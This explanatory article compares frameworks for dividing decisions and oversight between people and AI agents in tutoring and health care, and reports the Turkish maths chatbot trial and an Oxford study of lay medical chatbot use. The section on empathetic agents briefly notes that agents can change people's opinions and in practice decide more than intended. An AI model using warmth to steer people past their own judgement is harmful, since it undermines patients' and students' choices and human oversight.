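# How decisions and oversight are divided between people and AI agents in tutoring and health care

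## What is there to divide between a person and an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that pursues a task over several steps and may take actions as well as answer questions. In tutoring and health care, such agents usually run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text. An agent might draft a hint for a tutor to send to a student, interview a patient before the doctor comes in, or handle a request for more medication. In each case, someone has decided, deliberately or by default, which parts of the work the software does, which parts a person does, and who makes the final decision. Researchers in education, medicine, law and engineering have studied these arrangements, often under different names.

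Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) classified medical systems by what the software does, whether or not it is called an agent. They counted a system only if it worked towards a goal over several steps and had at least one mechanism such as planning, the use of outside tools or memory from one step to the next. A model that only writes a report from a scan does not meet this definition, but it would if it also called a separate program to outline the lesion, fetched the patient's records and the relevant guideline, and put the findings together.

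### The learner and the patient

Tutoring and health care involve two people besides the agent. The professional is the tutor, teacher or clinician who works with the agent, and the learner or patient is the person the work is for. In much office work, the same person requests the work and uses it. An analyst who asks for a spreadsheet can inspect it, and if the figures are right, it hardly matters who did the thinking. In tutoring it matters a great deal. An agent that correctly solves a student's equation may have taught the student nothing, because the point of the exercise was for the student to do the reasoning.

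In health care, the patient bears the harm from other people's mistakes, usually without the knowledge to spot them beforehand. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) names inaccurate medicine lists as one of the main causes of medication errors, and reports estimates that a substantial share of injuries from medicines is preventable.

Learners and patients also do some of the work themselves, such as completing exercises, describing symptoms and taking tablets. One system that Tabja Bortesi and colleagues reviewed pulled a patient's medicines from the hospital record, let the patient confirm them and add missing ones, and flagged the differences. The OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), published a year before ChatGPT, held that full automation may never be appropriate in education or medicine, and noted that the aims of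 education go well beyond tutoring in a subject.

### The five steps

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. They divided information processing into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

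An older and very influential tool is the single scale of ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. Ben Shneiderman, in a 2020 paper on the site of the STS Roundtable, objects that such a scale can describe only cases in which more automation means less human control. When the stages are considered separately, software may gather all the information and leave every choice to a person. Shneiderman has some reservations about the stages too, because he thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal.

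The stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing what to do and carrying it out. Teaching and medicine need a fifth step, checking the result, because a student may not understand a hint they are given. Sheridan, writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), included monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience among the jobs of a person who supervises automation. The research review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* treats monitoring outcomes as part of decision-making. It seems better to treat checking as a separate step, because the person or agent that checks the result need not be the one that chose the action, and often should not be.

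Two invented cases illustrate the steps. A student solving 2(x + 3) = 14 writes 2x + 3 = 14 and answers x = 5.5 instead of 4. A patient who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure medicine, asks the clinic for another three months' supply.

| Step | Wrong answer in algebra | Request for blood-pressure tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Read her working and her last few answers | Find the current dose, recent readings, the last kidney test and any new medicines |
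| Interpret it | She multiplied the x by 2 but not the 3, and did the same yesterday, so this is probably no slip | The pressure is under control, but the kidney test is 14 months old and the patient now takes ibuprofen daily, which together with lisinopril can harm the kidneys |
| Choose what to do | Have her try x = 1 in both 2(x + 3) and 2x + 3, which gives 8 and 5 | Renew for one month only, order a blood test, advise against the ibuprofen |
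| Carry it out | Write the message and send it | Send the prescription to the pharmacy, book the test, write to the patient |
| Check the result | Set 4(x + 2) = 20 and see whether she multiplies both terms | Read the test result and the next pressure readings |

Experienced tutors take the middle steps without announcing them. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), a study of how tutors respond to maths mistakes, describes an expert who identifies the error, then chooses a strategy and an intention. The study lists ten strategies, such as explaining a concept, giving a hint or simplifying the question, and ten intentions, such as correcting the mistake or getting the student to elaborate. It models the expert's reply as depending on the conversation so far and all three judgements. Two tutors can therefore agree about the error and still reply quite differently,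 and the study's dataset includes two expert replies for each conversation. The steps can also repeat. One of the intentions is to diagnose the mistake, and a tutor with that intention asks a question, then goes back to gathering information from the student's answer.

A designer can assign each step separately to the person or the agent. In the algebra case, an agent could read the student's working and identify the error, let the tutor choose a strategy, and then write a message that follows it. In the clinic, an agent would collect the readings and flag the ibuprofen, the doctor would choose the one-month renewal, and the agent would send it and book the test. In both cases the agent gathers, interprets and carries out, while the person chooses and checks. Another clinic might also let the agent choose when the readings are normal and the tests recent, much as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription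 renewals, and leave the choice to the doctor for everyone else. Both clinics' agents could accurately be called "semi-autonomous", but a patient would learn almost nothing from that term about which steps the agent performs.

Research on automating medication reconciliation has focused almost entirely on gathering information. Medication reconciliation means compiling the best possible list of what a patient takes, comparing it with what the hospital has ordered, and resolving the differences. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues matched those three tasks to gathering, interpreting and choosing, and used them to sort 94 studies of AI tools published over two decades. In 92 of the studies, the software only gathered information, mostly by extracting drug names and doses from clinical notes or recognising pills in photographs. In the other two, it also compared lists. In none did it choose what to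 do about a discrepancy. The review left out tools that run purely on fixed rules, and its search ended in June 2024, so the count is weak evidence about the newest agents.

### Who decides, who watches and who answers

A decision right is the authority to settle what happens, whoever proposed it. If an agent recommends the one-month renewal but the doctor is free to choose something else, the doctor holds the decision right, even if the agent did most of the analysis. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data-protection law, makes the same distinction between assisting systems, which make a suggestion that the health professional can accept or reject, and partially automated systems, which make the medical decision and ask for human input in certain instances. Handing over a case in this way is called escalation, whether it happens by a rule or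 by the agent's own judgement.

Changing how tasks are divided between a person and an agent can change the software's legal status. According to *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, an agent that retrieves passages and drafts text for a human to sign is a documentation aid. Once it writes data into the patient's record or proposes orders that the hospital's system can execute, it looks like a medical device, and its maker takes on duties such as quality management and monitoring the product after it is sold.

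In practice, the division can be less clear than the legal categories. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* traces the difficulty to the difference between informing a clinical decision and driving it, because the law goes by the software's intended purpose, while its actual influence depends on how people behave. A doctor who accepts every suggestion within two seconds has the right to decide but barely uses it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it, can cause this.

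Oversight means that a person watches, corrects or stops what an agent does. It differs from the fifth step, checking the result, because software can also do that step, for example by registering that the student got the next equation wrong. The OECD's model of classroom technology separates control from monitoring for a similar reason. Teachers who use Snappet, a learning program, let it choose each student's maths problems but still monitor the program fully, often through a dashboard.

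What a person can prevent depends on when they check the agent's work. Under prior approval, nothing reaches the learner or patient until a person releases it. Under live monitoring, a person watches the agent act and can interrupt. Under retrospective review, a person checks the agent's decisions after they have taken effect. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), makes a similar distinction. Under its "direct control", the AI stops and waits for the user; under "supervisory control", the user can intervene when required; and under "no control", the user cannot intervene in time. A tutor who has a stop button but must watch thirty chats at once is nominally monitoring them live, but is unlikely to intervene in time. The chapter also allows for hybrid devices, which use different forms of control for different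 functions. For example, an agent might send appointment reminders freely but send prescriptions only after a doctor approves them.

How much the timing matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme for organisations that build their own agents. The scheme borrows a five-level autonomy scale, which runs from the user as operator to the user as observer, and scores human supervision and reversibility separately. A high-risk score on any single dimension puts the whole agent in the top risk tier, so an agent whose actions are irreversible stays there even if a person is involved in every action. In the two invented cases, a tutor can correct a clumsy hint in the next message, so a weekly look through the logs may be enough, whereas nobody can take back a tablet that the patient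 has swallowed.

Accountability, meaning who answers for the result, is separate from the five steps and from oversight. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend and how far the work proceeds without human input. As a separate item, it recommends reporting who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* goes further and argues that people must keep ultimate authority in high-stakes settings such as clinical treatment, because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible consequences. The premise is easier to accept than the conclusion, since a hospital already answers for thousands of decisions that its director never sees. Accountability may require someone to set limits and inspect the work, but not to make each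 choice.

### How to read the studies

Much of the published evidence comes from tests done without real students or patients. Fan and colleagues sorted 557 studies of medical agents into five levels, from lowest to highest: fixed sets of test questions, simulated workflows, old patient records, evaluation by outside experts or on outside data, and prospective use in a working clinic. Most of the studies are at the lower levels. Approved products are not necessarily better documented. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by August 2024, in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the investigations were randomized trials.

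In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the agent. Any other differences between the groups are then due to luck, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the agent. Trials can randomize students, tutors or whole clinics. A trial that randomizes 40 tutors with 2,000 students between them provides less evidence than one that randomizes 2,000 students individually. A quasi-experiment compares groups that formed without randomization, such as clinics that adopted an agent early and clinics that waited. Researchers can adjust for the differences they know about, but they may miss others, such as more enthusiastic staff at the early clinics.

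Simulated consultations are common in studies of diagnosis. Actors learn a case and play the patient, by text or in person, for both the AI and real doctors. Because the researchers wrote the case, they know the right diagnosis, and no one is harmed if the agent misses it. However, the actors do not have the illness, so such a study can measure the quality of the questions, the diagnosis and the proposed treatment, but not whether patients get better.

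Results usually come with a 95% interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose students with an AI-assisted tutor pass a test 4 percentage points more often. If the interval runs from 1 to 7 points, the data are consistent with a small or moderate gain. If it runs from −2 to 10, the data are also consistent with no gain or a slight loss. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be a poor reason to conclude that the agent makes no difference.

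A trial of a supervised agent measures the joint result of the human's and the agent's work. If a fraction e of the agent's drafts contain a serious error and the tutor catches a fraction c of those, then e × (1 − c) of the drafts reach students with a serious error, leaving aside any good drafts that the tutor spoils. If the agent makes serious errors in 10% of drafts and the tutor catches 80% of them, 2% of drafts reach students with an error. The result is also 2% if the agent makes errors in 2% of drafts and the tutor approves everything unread. The students' test scores might look the same in both trials, but removing the tutor would multiply the errors by five in the first and change nothing in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to score the drafts before anyone edits them, or plant known errors among the drafts and count how many the tutor catches.

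## What do the main role models say about who decides?

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two models of how a person and an agent can work together. In the instructor-executor model, the person gives instructions or feedback and the agent carries out the task. In the equal partnership model, the two take part as equals. Other researchers have since used these terms with different meanings or drawn up finer scales, and education and medicine have their own classifications. Only some of these models specify who makes the final choice.

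### Instructors and executors

In the simplest version of the instructor-executor model, the person guides the agent at every step. A tutor might tell the agent to find the mistake in 2x + 3 = 14, then ask for a hint that doesn't give away the answer, then for a shorter one. Xi and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of human effort and, for some tasks, expertise. For example, a tutor who can't spot the algebra mistake won't know whether the agent has found it. Alternatively, the agent can do the task alone while the person gives feedback only now and then. This saves the person work but leaves choices to the agent, because anything the person doesn't comment on stays as the agent left it.

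Feedback can be quantitative, such as a thumbs up or down, a rating, or a preference between two answers. A thumbs-down is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether a hint was wrong, too long or too revealing. Ratings give more detail, though Xi and colleagues cite a study by Kreutzer and colleagues suggesting that users and experts can rate the same output quite differently. This could matter a lot in tutoring, where a student may highly rate a hint that does the exercise for them.

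Qualitative feedback comes in words, such as "have her try a number instead of explaining the rule". It conveys more of what the person wants, but the agent may misinterpret it. Some agents store these comments for later, and others draft several revisions and select one. The person can also edit the agent's text. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which combining several types of feedback gave better results.

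All of this counts as instructor-executor work, but who decides varies. A tutor who edits a hint before the student sees it decides what the student reads. If the tutor instead rates the hint the next day, the agent has already made that decision, and the rating can only improve later hints. Some agents in the survey judge whether a conversation is going well and ask for help when it isn't, so they also decide when the person is consulted.

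### Two kinds of equal partner

Xi and colleagues describe two kinds of equal partner. The "empathetic communicator" detects emotions in what a person says and replies in a fitting tone, sometimes with a matching face or voice. The "human-level participant" works with people on a shared task. In games that depend on negotiation, for example, it has to infer what the other players believe and want, form a joint plan, and make proposals they will accept. Similar agents work out what each partner knows, ask questions, and help with planning and scheduling.

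Only the human-level participant role is very relevant to who decides, and even here the equality is limited. Xi and colleagues want people involved to keep the agents controllable, because agents left to themselves may develop language that nobody else understands, and agents with complete freedom may cause unforeseen harm. An agent that people control may contribute as much to the discussion as they do, but it does not have an equal right to decide.

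The education and health systems the survey cites are early examples. Dona is a robot that helps students with registration. LISSA holds online conversations with adolescents on the autism spectrum, analyses their speech and facial expressions, and gives them immediate feedback on non-verbal cues. Hsu and colleagues developed ways to generate tailored replies to people seeking support with problems such as relationship stress or anxiety. The survey's descriptions of these systems are not evidence that students learned more or that patients got better.

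Dona fits the instructor-executor model well enough, since a student asks for something and the robot helps do it. LISSA is harder to place, because the agent gives feedback to the human. Xi and colleagues cite both LISSA and the work of Hsu and colleagues under both models, first as assistants and then as empathetic communicators. The two models evidently overlap, and a system can move from one to the other without any change in who decides what.

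### When the executor has the last word

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models*, took up Xi and colleagues' distinction but changed the meaning of "executor". In their assistor-executor framework, the assistor offers information, guidance or suggestions, and the executor makes the final decision. Either the human or the software can be the executor. For Xi and colleagues, the executor is always the agent, which carries out what the human wants.

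If the clinic's agent recommends the one-month renewal and the doctor accepts it, rejects it or picks from a short list of alternatives, Huang and colleagues call the doctor the executor. If the agent decides on the renewal and the doctor only comments on its work, they call the agent the executor and the doctor the assistant. They note that this second arrangement is also called "human-in-the-loop". Many patients would probably take that phrase to mean that the doctor has the final say, but here the agent does. The methods of this kind in their survey also rest on the assumption that human feedback is always correct, which is a strong assumption for a busy clinic.

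Huang and colleagues also define equal partnership more exactly, dividing it into two forms. In triage-based cooperation, each party independently decides a share of the cases. In joint cooperation, both parties' judgements are combined into one result, as in trials of AI as a second judge. An agent that renews routine prescriptions while a doctor handles the rest would be an equal partner under the triage form. But "equal" would be an odd description if the doctor had chosen which cases were routine, and even odder if the agent had, because the agent would then control which patients the doctor sees. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that shared decision-making complicates accountability.

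### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so an excellent agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. Their example is a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI, but the levels also apply to a tutor teaching algebra and a clinic treating high blood pressure.

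At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent when needed. The agent may make unprompted suggestions but acts on them only with the user's approval. For example, a tutor might highlight a line of the student's working, ask the agent what went wrong, and write the reply. A doctor might ask the agent for a summary of a patient's last three kidney tests, then decide on the prescription alone. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and for users who are trying to build a skill.

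At level 2, the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan, take on tasks and communicate often, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. While the tutor talks a student through the mistake, the agent prepares practice problems, and the tutor rewrites two of them. In the clinic, the agent drafts a treatment plan and collects home readings. The doctor changes the plan, examines the patient and finishes the letter the agent began.

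A user at level 3 is a consultant, and the agent leads. It plans and carries out work over a longer period, asking for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly. An agent at this level might run two weeks of algebra practice and ask the tutor whether the student should move on to word problems. In health care, it might run a programme of home blood-pressure checks and ask a nurse how often the patient can manage them. The timing of these questions matters, because a nurse consulted after the patient has given up on the programme can contribute little.

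At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or other credentials, or is about to do something consequential. The tutoring agent teaches alone but asks before it moves a student to a lower course. The clinic's agent handles renewals but asks the doctor to approve any change of dose. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They worry that users will lose interest and approve everything, and that an agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential. In the clinic, for example, a renewal that looks routine may be consequential if the patient has started taking ibuprofen.

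At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise influence it. For example, a practice app chooses every problem and writes every reply while a teacher reads the logs, or a clinic's agent renews or refuses every prescription while a doctor reads them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They find these agents easier to justify where human intervention has been shown to make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment, which might include a simulated ward where medical students practise on virtual patients.

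The word "approver" can mislead because prior approval is possible at both level 1, where the tutor asks for a draft and sends it, and level 4, if the user has told the agent to request approval before every message. The tutor plans the lesson at level 1, while the agent plans it at level 4. The levels mainly describe who takes the initiative, so a person can have the same power to refuse with agents at different levels.

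An agent's autonomy level is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. They also argue that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two pose similar risks. They have so far only sketched a way to measure levels, which is to start an agent without help and add human involvement until it reaches a set success threshold.

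### Scales from the classroom and the clinic

Inge Molenaar's chapter for the OECD adapts the car industry's six levels of driving automation to teaching. At level 0, the teacher has full control. At level 1, software provides materials and information, such as a dashboard of right and wrong answers. At level 2, partial automation, it takes over specific tasks, as Snappet does when it chooses maths problems. At level 3, conditional automation, it takes over more tasks and alerts the teacher if a student is progressing more slowly than expected. Cognitive Tutor, for example, selects problems and gives feedback on each step. At level 4, which Molenaar illustrates with MathSpring, the software runs the learning within one subject and the teacher does not need to monitor it. At level 5, it would replace the teacher. Molenaar suggests that the language-learning program Alelo may develop in that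 direction.

A later chapter by Molenaar, Baten and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, distinguishes more clearly between partial and conditional automation. Software can adapt the feedback within a problem, the choice of the next problem, or the order of topics. Under partial automation it adapts one of these, and under conditional automation it can adapt several. This makes products easier to classify, but it treats the tasks as equally important, even though choosing the next equation affects a student for two minutes and choosing the order of topics may affect the whole term. Molenaar and colleagues also warn that when software chooses the problems, students have less need to monitor and control their own learning and may not learn how to do so.

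Ouyang and Jiao's three paradigms centre on the learner instead. Craig and Kay (2024) summarise them in *Artificial Intelligence and Education*, a university primer. In the AI-directed paradigm, the AI directs the learning and the student is a recipient. In the AI-supported paradigm, the student is a collaborator, and in the AI-empowered paradigm, the student leads. "Empowered" refers to the learner, who has the most control in this last paradigm. The scheme is useful for asking whether a student still does the thinking, but it has no separate role for the teacher.

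Medicine's best-known classification in the United States has a more practical purpose, which is to keep the wording consistent in the codes that doctors use to report services involving AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains these codes, and its *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains the three classes. Assistive AI detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. Augmentative AI analyses or quantifies the data in a clinically meaningful way, but a doctor or other qualified professional still has to interpret the output. Autonomous AI interprets the data and reaches conclusions independently. The scheme does not define AI itself.

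"Autonomous" in this scheme describes the interpretation, and the doctor may still decide what to do. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides the class into three levels. At level I, the AI draws a conclusion and offers options, but nothing happens until a professional acts. At level II, it initiates a diagnosis or treatment option and alerts the professional, who can override it. At level III, it initiates treatment, and the professional must act to contest it. An AI that recommends a one-month renewal and waits for the doctor could be "autonomous" at level I, while Feng and colleagues would give low autonomy to an agent that never acts without its user. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel in charge has since revised the definitions but kept the core structure.

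Real products can be hard to sort into the classes. Robeznieks, in *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices*, a news article for the AMA, gives software that helps assess the severity of coronary artery disease as an example of augmentative AI, which fits the definition. His example of assistive AI is a rules-based algorithm that helps doctors choose a patient's best cancer treatment, which seems to involve more than detecting data.

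### Partnership as three "contracts"

Zhai (2026), in *Generative AI User Experience*, starts from the experience of working with a chatbot in education. He describes the relationship as three "contracts", meaning expectations that are mostly unspoken and can change with use. The epistemic contract concerns what the user trusts and accepts as knowledge. The agency contract concerns who generates ideas, evaluates them, monitors progress and decides when the task is finished. The accountability contract concerns authorship, disclosure and who answers for mistakes. Zhai calls a fairly stable combination of all three a partnership mode. Two students who use a chatbot equally often may be in different modes, one relying on it for answers and the other questioning and revising its output.

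Zhai applies this to two classroom systems. In CLAIS, an AI speaker joins three or four trainee teachers as a peer and takes its turn explaining the material. Students tend to trust its explanations, but nobody has settled who is responsible for them. ArgueAgent pairs students who disagree about a scientific question, then prompts or challenges them when the discussion stalls. The students control the content of the discussion while the AI controls much of the process, a division that would be hard to show in a model with a single scale of control.

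The account can describe a change that nobody decided on, which is an advantage over the numbered scales. If a teacher tells students to check every answer and they stop after a month of good answers, the agency contract has changed even though the official rules have not. The account is less useful for settling who should decide. An expectation that develops between a student and a chatbot doesn't give either of them authority over a grade, and Zhai notes that teachers remain accountable for assessment even when students use AI independently. He also presents his analyses of the two systems as theoretical illustrations, not new data, so they cannot show that either mode helps students learn.

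### A third party in the room

Most of these models describe two parties, but tutoring and health care usually involve three. A tutoring agent follows a teacher's instructions, gives a student exercises and corrections, and sometimes refuses the student's requests. Xi and colleagues' terms would make it an executor towards the teacher and something close to an instructor towards the student. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which works when an assistant takes instructions from only one person. If a student can question or ignore the agent at any moment, while the teacher only sees the logs the next morning, the same agent is at level 1 for the student and close to level 5 for the teacher.

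Research on classrooms has a similar gap. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) observes that work on combining human and artificial intelligence in the classroom, including Molenaar's, mostly concerns teachers and AI and often omits the students' perspective. By contrast, *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma et al., 2026) describes how control and information shift away from the teacher when students talk to an AI in chats the teacher cannot easily see or interpret. This happens even if nobody has formally changed the teacher's role.

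A defender of the two-party models could reply that one can apply them twice, once to the teacher and the agent and once to the agent and the student. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a systematic review, supports this by noting that a single system can combine different levels of human control and automation for different tasks and users. Feng and colleagues also allow for chains in which a person uses a chatbot that uses a specialised medical agent.

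This reply works as long as the two people want compatible things. But the teacher may tell the agent to give only hints while the student asks for the full solution, or the clinic may set a limit of one month while the patient asks for three. Accurate descriptions of the agent and the teacher, and of the agent and the student, may still not settle whose instruction the agent should follow. Someone has to set an order of priority, and a good three-party model would have to include it.

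### A kind voice and the right to decide

The other weakness is that Xi and colleagues classify the empathetic communicator as an equal partner because of how it communicates, which doesn't determine what it has the authority to decide. An agent may comfort an anxious patient very well and have no authority to change their medication, while a simple electronic form can decide a case by rejecting a prescription renewal.

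The best argument for their view is that an agent's manner affects how people use the rights they have. Xi and colleagues cite research in which agents changed people's opinions, and a patient who feels understood may accept advice they would have rejected from a colder system. Zhai's account also supports this argument, since students may treat a fluent AI peer as an authority even though no teacher gave it that role. If so, a warm agent could in practice decide more than its designers intended. That possibility is a good reason to measure how often people accept an agent's suggestions, including bad ones, but it doesn't justify calling the agent an equal, because the patient can still refuse and the doctor still has to sign.

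### The models and the five steps

In the table, "open" means the model does not clearly assign the step to anyone. For the longer scales, the table includes only the levels that differ most.

| Model | Gather information | Interpret it | Choose what to do | Carry it out | Check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues: instructor-executor | Open | Open | Person sets the task; agent may choose the means | Agent | Person, through feedback |
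| Xi and colleagues: human-level participant | Both | Both | Both, by negotiation | Both | Open |
| Xi and colleagues: empathetic communicator | Agent, about emotions | Agent, about emotions | Open | Agent replies | Open |
| Huang and colleagues: human as executor | Open | Software proposes solutions | Human | Open | Human monitors the software |
| Huang and colleagues: software as executor | Open | Software | Software | Open | Human, through feedback |
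| Feng and colleagues: user as operator | Agent, on request | User, with help | User | User, or agent with approval | User |
| Feng and colleagues: user as consultant | Agent | Agent, with user's advice | Agent, with user's advice | Agent | User comments and can pause the agent |
| Feng and colleagues: user as observer | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | User reads logs and can switch it off |
| Molenaar's OECD scale: partial automation | Software | Software and teacher | Software for specific tasks, teacher for the rest | Software for specific tasks, teacher for the rest | Teacher |
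| Ouyang and Jiao | Open | Open | AI, both or learner, depending on the paradigm | Open | Open |
| AMA: assistive | AI | Physician | Physician, by implication | Open | Open |
| AMA: autonomous, level I | Open | AI | Physician, from the AI's options | Physician | Open |
| AMA: autonomous, level III | Open | AI | AI, unless a physician contests it | AI | Physician, on own initiative |
| Zhai: partnership modes | Open | Varies with the agency contract | Varies with the agency contract | Varies with the agency contract | Varies with the agency contract |

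## What happens when the learner or patient directs the AI?

A student who asks a chatbot for homework help, or someone who types their symptoms into one, is the instructor in the instructor-executor model, and no professional takes part. Many of these chatbots are barely agents because they only answer questions, but the division of roles is the same.

| Step | Student with a practice problem | Person with symptoms |
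|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Student decides what to type in | Person decides which symptoms to mention, unless the chatbot asks |
| Interpret it | Chatbot | Chatbot suggests conditions; person judges which fit |
| Choose what to do | Student decides whether to ask for a hint or the answer | Person decides whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance |
| Carry it out | Chatbot writes the solution | Person |
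| Check the result | Student | Person |

The lay person holds every decision right and does all the oversight, often without the knowledge that either requires.

### A maths trial with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial covered about 15% of the term's maths in three grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

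The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes but no AI. Another had "GPT Base", a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with safeguards. A teacher was in the room, but in the AI groups their job during practice was to stop students from opening other websites.

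The two chatbots looked identical to students and differed only in their hidden prompts, which appear in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. GPT Base's prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. GPT Tutor's prompt told it never to give the full solution, to ask for the student's own work first, and to begin with as little help as possible. It also contained the correct answer and a list of likely mistakes, both written by teachers. For a problem that asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the teachers suggested first asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and warned that some students would give the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

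Independent graders marked the work. The scores below are out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Arm | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points lost on the exam for GPT Base, so the harm is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points lost to 2 gained. The safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the much better practice scores did not lead to better exam scores. The exam came right after practice, so the trial did not measure what students remembered weeks later.

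The students didn't notice the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. Students who misjudge their own learning can't reliably judge whether a chatbot helped them, so asking them is a poor way to evaluate it.

### Why an agent that executes well can defeat the purpose

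The harm may have come from the chatbot teaching students mistakes, or from students using it as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch", getting answers without doing the thinking. When the researchers asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly only 51% of the time.

However, GPT Base's mistakes don't explain the results well. When it tended to make logical errors on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem, but the researchers found no sign that they did worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, even though students who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the sessions they increasingly asked for help or attempted the problem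 themselves.

In the researchers' statistical model, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always solved correctly, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did. The estimated effect on the exam was still a loss of 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Accurate answers made the chatbot far more useful for finishing the exercise, but apparently no better for learning. The crutch explanation is therefore more convincing, although errors may have added to the harm. Comparing the two chatbots isn't enough to separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor had both the correct answers and the instruction to withhold them.

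Suppose the student who multiplies only the x in 2(x + 3) = 14 asks a chatbot for the answer and copies down x = 4. The chatbot has followed the instruction perfectly, but by taking over the interpreting and the carrying out, it has removed the steps that the exercise was meant to train. (Professionals who rely on automation risk losing skills they already have, which is a related but separate problem.)

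People have always handed skills over to tools, as with calculators and arithmetic, but Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots are different because they cover a much broader range of intellectual skills and are unreliable, so users need those same skills to check them. As models improve, their argument will depend less on reliability and more on breadth. Asking for the answer is fine when someone just needs the answer, as when an adult is working out a loan payment, but it is a problem when the request conflicts with the purpose of the task.

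In GPT Tutor, teachers and researchers resolved that conflict by deciding in advance how much the agent could reveal. Students could still choose which problem to work on and what to ask, but the teachers' and researchers' instructions took priority over theirs. This is a limited form of professional control, exercised before the conversation starts, and no one approves individual messages.

### Medical advice without a doctor

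*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) examined the equivalent arrangement in health care. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill in everyday life. For each, they agreed on the best of five options, which ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

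Participants played the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

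When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

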